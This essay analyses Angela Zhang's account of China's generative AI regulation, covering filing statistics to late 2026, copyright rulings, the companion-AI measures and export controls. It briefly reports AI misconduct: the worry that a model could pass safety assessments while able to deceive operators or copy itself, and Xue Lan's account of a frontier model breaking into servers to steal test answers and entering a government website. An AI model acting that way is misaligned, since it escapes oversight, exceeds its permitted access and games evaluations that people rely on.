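Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said that Chinese companies had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024, of which only about 40 had regulatory approval. Zhang sees the difference as a gap in oversight. She argues that a vast amount of AI activity goes largely unregulated because the Interim Measures exempt research, internal tools and services for businesses.

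The same figures could show the opposite. If most of the other 200 or so developers wanted to serve the public and were waiting for permission, the CAC was holding back five models for every one it approved. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how many of the unapproved models belonged to companies that never planned a public service, how many were in the queue, and how many were serving the public without permission. Only the last group would show that the CAC was failing to enforce its own rule. The regime excludes the first group by design, and Zhang can fairly object to that design, but those models are not evidence of how strictly the CAC treats companies that seek approval. The ratio is also rough, because the tally of 40 approvals that Zhang gives elsewhere includes applications as well as models.

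Zhang provides some evidence that the requirement restrains companies. She writes that licensing at home, together with a weak economy, has led many Chinese start-ups to look abroad. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier point that the narrow filing duty particularly helps smaller start-ups, unless filing is a minor burden for Baidu and a serious one for a small company that has to file its own model. But her source for the move abroad is a *Foreign Affairs* article from 2 June 2023, before the Interim Measures existed. At most, it can show that start-ups were reacting to earlier rules or to the stricter April draft.

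### The record to late 2026

The CAC now publishes its counts every two months. The 2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The January and February 2026 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the March and April figures from a later Digital Policy Alert entry. The July and August figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest from the CAC's November notice. Subtraction gives the figures up to the end of 2024 and for May and June 2026.

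| Period | New national filings | New local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| **Total at 31 October 2026** | **1,245** | **955** |

Whatever kept the number of filings near 40 in January 2024 did not last. The CAC completed more than three times as many in September and October 2026 alone. Local registrations overtook national filings only in the summer of 2026, so the lawyers' description of companies that merely register locally fits the newest products much better than the market of 2023. National review has continued, and even established services return to it. In November 2026, for example, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) appeared alongside news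 that Apple had completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

These numbers support Zhang's claim that the regime has not stifled the industry. They are weaker evidence that the CAC has relaxed its standards, because the number of companies wanting approval has surely grown too. The notice lists completed filings but not applications, refusals or waiting times, so the same totals could come from a regulator that approved almost everyone or from one that rejected half of a much larger pool of applicants.

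### Power and capacity

Filing is also relevant to the dispute over the CAC's strength. Yeo grants that the agency may be short of resources, as Zhang says, but doubts that such a powerful body lacks regulatory capacity. Zhang's article partly supports Yeo. She writes that the CAC draws its authority from a Party commission that Xi chairs, that it grew out of the propaganda department, and that it has expanded into areas far from censorship, such as share offerings and price discrimination.

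Filing lets the CAC, which has great authority but limited staff, control a large industry. Companies run the tests and write the reports, and the CAC can refuse any service it dislikes. Local offices handle the derivative products. Their workloads are uneven. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, and 147 registered applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

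A shortage of staff could also explain the lighter procedure. When hundreds of apps use the same few models, a full national review of each app would mostly repeat work the CAC has already done. Even a regulator with no interest in promoting AI would want to avoid that. The easing that Zhang attributes to a preference for growth may owe as much to the CAC's workload, as her own remark about its scarce resources suggests.

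### Enforcement and the cost of compliance

The CAC's power is clearest where the authorities have kept services off the market. By February 2023 they had barred Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms. Around the beginning of August, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. According to Zhang, it did so on official orders. Such enforcement requires few inspectors because a handful of companies control how apps reach users. Requiring products to display a filing number makes it easier still, since an app store or a rival can spot a product without one.

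Writing in early 2024, Zhang found that the authorities had not yet used any of the recent AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for infringing someone's rights. Together with the filing regime, this suggests that China is strict about who may enter the market and much less strict about what companies do to individuals afterwards. This roughly matches the bifurcated approach she describes, but it fits poorly with her broader conclusion that regulators have put development ahead of information control.

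Evidence on the burden of compliance is thinner. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, Zhipu warned investors of a substantial burden from half a dozen or more sets of AI rules before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. It also said it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, and that failure could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in disclosures to investors, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Zhipu gave no figure for the burden. Investors still valued the company at more than $6 billion.

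Still, Zhipu is a useful test because it was in the first group that the CAC cleared in August 2023 and had helped write the 2024 standard. If filing were the main burden, Zhipu should already have been through the hardest part. The duty it singled out, acting as a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal, lasts as long as the service runs. Companies must also keep officials informed as their technology changes, and regulators pay the most attention to the apps they think have the greatest influence on public opinion. Scrutiny of a successful chatbot is therefore likely to increase after approval.

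## Competitive advantage, safety risks and the forecast of a later crackdown

Zhang expects lenient regulation at home to help Chinese AI companies gain on their European and American rivals at first. But she also expects risks to build up unreported until an accident provokes a crackdown like the one that hit China's internet companies in 2020.

### The short-term advantage

Seven weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, called regulation an "enabler" for Chinese AI companies. Her longer article supports this by comparing three jurisdictions. In the EU, AI companies already faced laws on data protection, online content and dominant platforms. The AI Act was about to add duties that companies had to meet before launch, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

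The United States had no comprehensive AI law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to disclose safety test results, but did not make clear what would happen if the results were bad. The pressure on American developers came mainly from private lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation, which pushed companies to pay for training data. Chinese developers did not face European fines or private lawsuits on that scale.

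Zhang expected the advantage to shrink once Chinese companies moved abroad and had to follow foreign rules. A Shanghai lawyer makes the same point in *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (Yicai Global, August 2026).

### Copyright and liability in the courts

Zhang's main evidence that judges were also lenient is a ruling of 27 November 2023, in which the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright could protect a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiff had chosen and arranged a series of prompts and settings, and the court treated the software as a tool, much like a camera. The US Copyright Office had taken the opposite view, even for an artist who had tried more than 600 prompts. The presiding judge said in an interview that protection would encourage people to use AI for creative work.

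That remark supports Zhang's reading, but the ruling also had a precedent. Stephens's *Copyright Litigation in China* describes the 2019 Dreamwriter case, in which a court protected an article written by a program because editors had selected its data and templates. That case was decided well before the Interim Measures, so the Beijing judges did not need a new policy signal to rule as they did.

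Zhang also argues that the ruling could backfire. Creators of similar AI images may flood the courts with disputes, and cheap AI content may discourage human artists and writers, whose work developers need as training data. In *China's short-sighted AI regulation* (The Strategist, 2023), she adds that the legal trend could lead to massive job losses in creative industries and public discontent. But data quality would also be at risk without copyright for AI images. The same essay notes that artists would then be tempted to hide how they made their images, and developers would find it harder to keep machine-made material out of their training data.

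Zhang also predicted that courts would grant AI companies more exceptions for using copyrighted material, but the next well-known case went against an AI company. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a service that had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, at users' request. In *Copyrighting, Right*, Costigan calls it the first case to find an AI firm liable for copyright infringement. The court used the Interim Measures to help define the care a provider owes, and faulted the company for lacking a complaints channel, warnings to users and labels on its images. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held another platform liable for its part in users' sharing of Ultraman models.

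The Guangzhou ruling contradicts Zhang's statement that nobody had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese company responsible for an infringement. Her article cites a European vote of 13 March 2024, so she was still working on it a month after the ruling. But the damages were only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and the court did not order the company to remove Ultraman from any training data, because the company had used another firm's model. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That case covered hundreds of thousands of works, so the sums are not directly comparable, but Chinese courts have clearly not made copyright a serious cost for AI companies.

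None of these rulings binds other courts. The Beijing Internet Court's model AI cases of September 2025 covered copyright in AI-generated works, but the National Law Review cautions that such cases may carry limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has endorsed them.

### How the comparison has changed

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's AI orders, including the one Zhang had considered the most significant American step. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Both changes narrow the regulatory gap that was supposed to benefit Chinese companies.

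American states have moved the other way. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, argues that the United States is decentralising AI regulation, not abandoning it. By October 2025, lawmakers in 42 states had introduced 210 bills on private-sector AI. California, Illinois and New York now require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). Zhang sees this patchwork as a competitive advantage for the United States because states can learn from one another's experiments. In 2024 she had treated lighter regulation as the advantage, so she now gives more weight to how well a system corrects its mistakes.

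In a summer 2026 interview with The Innovator, *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, Zhang puts Chinese companies' AI models only a few months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheehan (2026) observes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Beijing regulated AI and Chinese companies then took off. This sequence refutes the claim that the rules would stifle the industry, but it does not show that lenient rules caused the success.

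In *China's Tech Tightrope*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Zhang instead credits the best-known success, DeepSeek's efficient models, to private initiative and to American chip restrictions, which forced the company to economise. She doubts that the Chinese government contributed.

Her claim is stronger for robots and self-driving cars. TMTPost's *USC教授张湖月：法律规制正成为中国物理AI超越美国软硬件优势的隐形“第六层蛋糕”* (2026) reports her saying in June 2026 that physical AI, unlike generative AI, depends heavily on legal infrastructure. Baidu started on driverless cars six years after its American rival Waymo, but broader road permits let it overtake Waymo in distance driven. It had reached more than 20 cities, while Waymo had reached six. A company can gain driving experience only on roads its cars are allowed to use, whereas a chatbot developer can train and test a model without comparable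 permission.

### From lenient rules to accidents

Zhang expects the Chinese government to act decisively once a risk is clear, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy. But many AI risks remain speculative until something goes wrong, and by then it may be too late to reverse the harm.

Zhang first points out that the Interim Measures exempt internal tools and services for businesses, so a fault in industrial software could go unexamined. She also worries about fraud, because China's large underground trade in counterfeit goods and fake reviews could readily adopt AI. Services offered to the public do undergo a security assessment, but it concentrates on a model's output. A model could pass and still be able to deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines.

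Zhang also found few safeguards outside the filing regime. Ethics review relied on universities and companies to police themselves, though competition gave companies a reason to put safety second. Citing a 2023 report by the consultancy Concordia AI, she wrote that some leading Chinese models had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities, and that their developers had done little to align them beyond training on people's ratings of their answers.

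The last step in Zhang's argument comes from the dynamic pyramid model. Officials are under pressure to promote AI, which may impair their professional judgement, and bad news reaches the leaders late. Zhang points to Covid, the 2021 energy shortage, the property crisis and the falling birth rate as problems the government allowed to grow until they were very hard to fix.

This step is more convincing for harms such as fraud, job losses and emotional dependence, which accumulate among people with little influence, as the grievances of couriers and small merchants did. The leadership would hear about a cyberattack on a bank within hours. For sudden accidents, Zhang's point about assessments is more relevant than her point about hierarchy, because the outcome depends on whether anyone tested the system beforehand.

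The incidents that Chinese experts now cite happened abroad. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, wrote in October 2026 that a foreign frontier model had broken into an open-source platform's servers in July and stolen the answers to a test. Xue also mentioned a model that had entered another country's government website. Such accidents probably depend on a model's capability as much as on the law, and Zhang had acknowledged that China trailed in the most advanced models. The lack of a known Chinese case is also only weak evidence of safety, because censorship and cautious officials would make one harder to discover.

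### Cooperation and chip controls

Zhang concludes that other countries should work with China on AI safety, because international rules can partly make up for weak domestic ones. She criticises Western politicians who would exclude China, such as the former British prime minister Liz Truss, who said it was a mistake to invite the country to the 2023 AI safety summit.

She also wants Washington to reconsider its restrictions on chip exports. In her view, they encourage China to build a separate industry, which makes it harder for the United States to see what Chinese laboratories are doing. When Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, Huawei gained customers whom Nvidia could no longer supply. By 2025 she was also arguing that the controls align private companies with the state, because companies that cannot buy foreign chips need the government's help to replace them. She predicted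 a breakthrough in Chinese chips within a few years.

Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want to keep advanced chips from China for national security reasons. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Zhang for the podcast, said in his introduction that DeepSeek's success did not prove the controls would fail, and that there was a very good chance they would matter if they stayed in place. Zhang's description of the industry supports their case, since she called semiconductors China's bottleneck in both 2025 and 2026. If that is right, the controls slow the development of systems whose accidents she fears, even if they also make it less visible.

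Easing the controls might not restore American influence either. In the 2026 interview, Zhang said China itself tightly restricts purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, despite enormous domestic demand. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips so that local producers can learn and cut costs.

The American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xue, and the first meeting took place in mid-September with the dispute over chips still unresolved. The timing is somewhat at odds with Zhang's remark in 2025 that the biggest obstacle to cooperation was the absence of a disaster, since the leaders agreed to talk two months before the July break-in. Her prediction may still hold for accepting limits, which is a much bigger step than talking. She favoured an international scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,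 which would give governments a shared view of what AI can do. Xue reports that safety institutes remain divided into political camps and that existing international mechanisms have achieved little.

### What might trigger a crackdown

In The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, Zhang says a massive misuse of AI that threatens social stability could bring a sudden shift to strict regulation. Such an incident would strengthen the internet regulators relative to the agencies that promote technology.

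An incident might have to be roughly as serious as the collapse of the lending platform Ezubao to trigger a crackdown. But a single politically sensitive deepfake might alarm China's leaders more than a fraud with many victims.

In *High Wire*, Zhang also expects American caution about regulating AI to discourage China from regulating aggressively, because strict rules could set it back in the AI race. Yeo is sceptical, citing the CAC's tight control of online content and Xi's 2014 statement that there is no national security without cybersecurity. Events since 2025 give each of them some support. Although Washington loosened federal policy, the CAC kept issuing rules. But those rules restrict particular uses of AI and leave companies largely free to build stronger models, which is what China and the United States are racing to do.

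Yeo also leaves open whether a shift will come at all, so it helps to set out in advance how the possible outcomes would differ.

| | Continued leniency | Crackdown | Steady rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | Few, with vague duties | Many at once, from several agencies | One problem at a time, with notice |
| Trigger | None strong enough to change policy | A crisis or the leaders' anger | A specific harm, before it becomes a crisis |
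| Enforcement | Rare and mild | Sudden, against prominent companies | Regular and limited to the rule's subject |
| Effect on investors | Confidence grows | They flee the whole industry | They avoid the affected product |

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The content labelling rules fit the last column. The CAC and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect that September. Providers must add visible labels to material that could mislead people and hidden labels to the file's metadata, while platforms must check for them. The rules cover the whole industry, but companies had almost six months to prepare.

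The measures of 10 April 2026 on human-like AI services are a harder test of Zhang's account. According to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), they cover services offering sustained emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and education tools that don't offer it. Providers may not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or offer minors virtual partners. They must also send a reminder to every user who has been using the service for more than two hours. A service needs a security assessment at launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The measures also restore the fine that the CAC dropped from the 2023 rules, and double its upper limit if someone is seriously harmed.

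These measures regulate how a system behaves towards its users, which weakens Zhang's criticism that Chinese assessments look only at content. They also address a harm that had not yet become a national crisis. In a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 percent showed signs of dependence on AI. The Chinese protections go further than European law on several points, although the European Commission proposed its own rules for minors in September 2026.

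The industry's response looked more like a crackdown. On 15 July, the day the measures took effect, Alibaba's Qianwen ended its companion service. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its service two weeks earlier. The maximum fine of about $28,000 is too small to explain why large companies gave up a popular feature. They may have feared what else the authorities could do to them, which would fit Zhang's model. Or they may have found it cheaper to remove the feature than to run a general-purpose chatbot under the new duties, especially as the term "sustained emotional interaction" is vague. The second explanation seems more likely, because ByteDance kept a separate companion app and the regulators did not move on to the rest of the industry.

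In October 2026, China's leadership both promoted AI and called for precautions. On 9 October, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published opinions on technology-led growth. One passage calls for AI in every industry and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Two weeks later, the State Council's General Office issued opinions on adapting to AI in ways that support employment, a subject on which Zhang had predicted trouble in 2023. This planning suggests that leaders do not learn of problems only after a crisis, although such documents set goals and may change little in practice.

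Other signals point towards more control. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* discusses a September article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI. Officials elsewhere could take this as a cue. But one minister's article carries less weight than a joint Party and cabinet document that still puts wider use of AI first.

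On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. These controls don't fit well in any column of the table because they both limit what companies may do with their technology and protect a national lead.

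### Other explanations, and Zhang's newer one

The legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, sees a pattern of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems. She helped draft the standards used in filing, so she is part of the system she describes, but the labelling and companion rules fit her account.

Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy follows a different cycle, swinging with how China sees its technological strength and its economy. On this view, controls should tighten when the leaders feel confident, even without an accident. The new rules of 2025 and 2026 followed DeepSeek's success, as this account would predict, but the economy was still weak, which should have favored looser controls.

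Angela Zhang has partly changed her emphasis. In early 2025 she still called Chinese AI regulation "really, really lax" and warned of a later disaster. In November she repeated that centralised government brings fragility. *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), however, likens the government to a company such as Apple, which builds a system in which others compete. It lists bad investments, excess capacity and inefficiency as risks, but does not mention AI accidents.

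By that summer, she was summing up the strategy as "grow, govern, and guard". The state first attracts companies to an industry, then sets rules for it, and finally stops data, skilled people and technology from leaving the country. The October export controls look like an example of guarding. At this stage the state tightens control because the industry has matured and there is something to protect, even without a disaster. Unlike a crackdown of the 2020 kind, which destroys companies' value, guarding an industry may leave them profitable but less free to move.

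The state's stake in DeepSeek shows how its control can grow without drawing much attention. Zhang says the National AI Fund bought less than 0.3 percent of the company in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, yet was the only investor to receive voting rights. She interprets the purchase as a way to understand what DeepSeek is doing and to steer it towards Chinese chips. If she is right, officials have a source of information inside a leading laboratory and need not wait for a scandal to learn about problems there. They lacked such a source at most internet companies before 2020.
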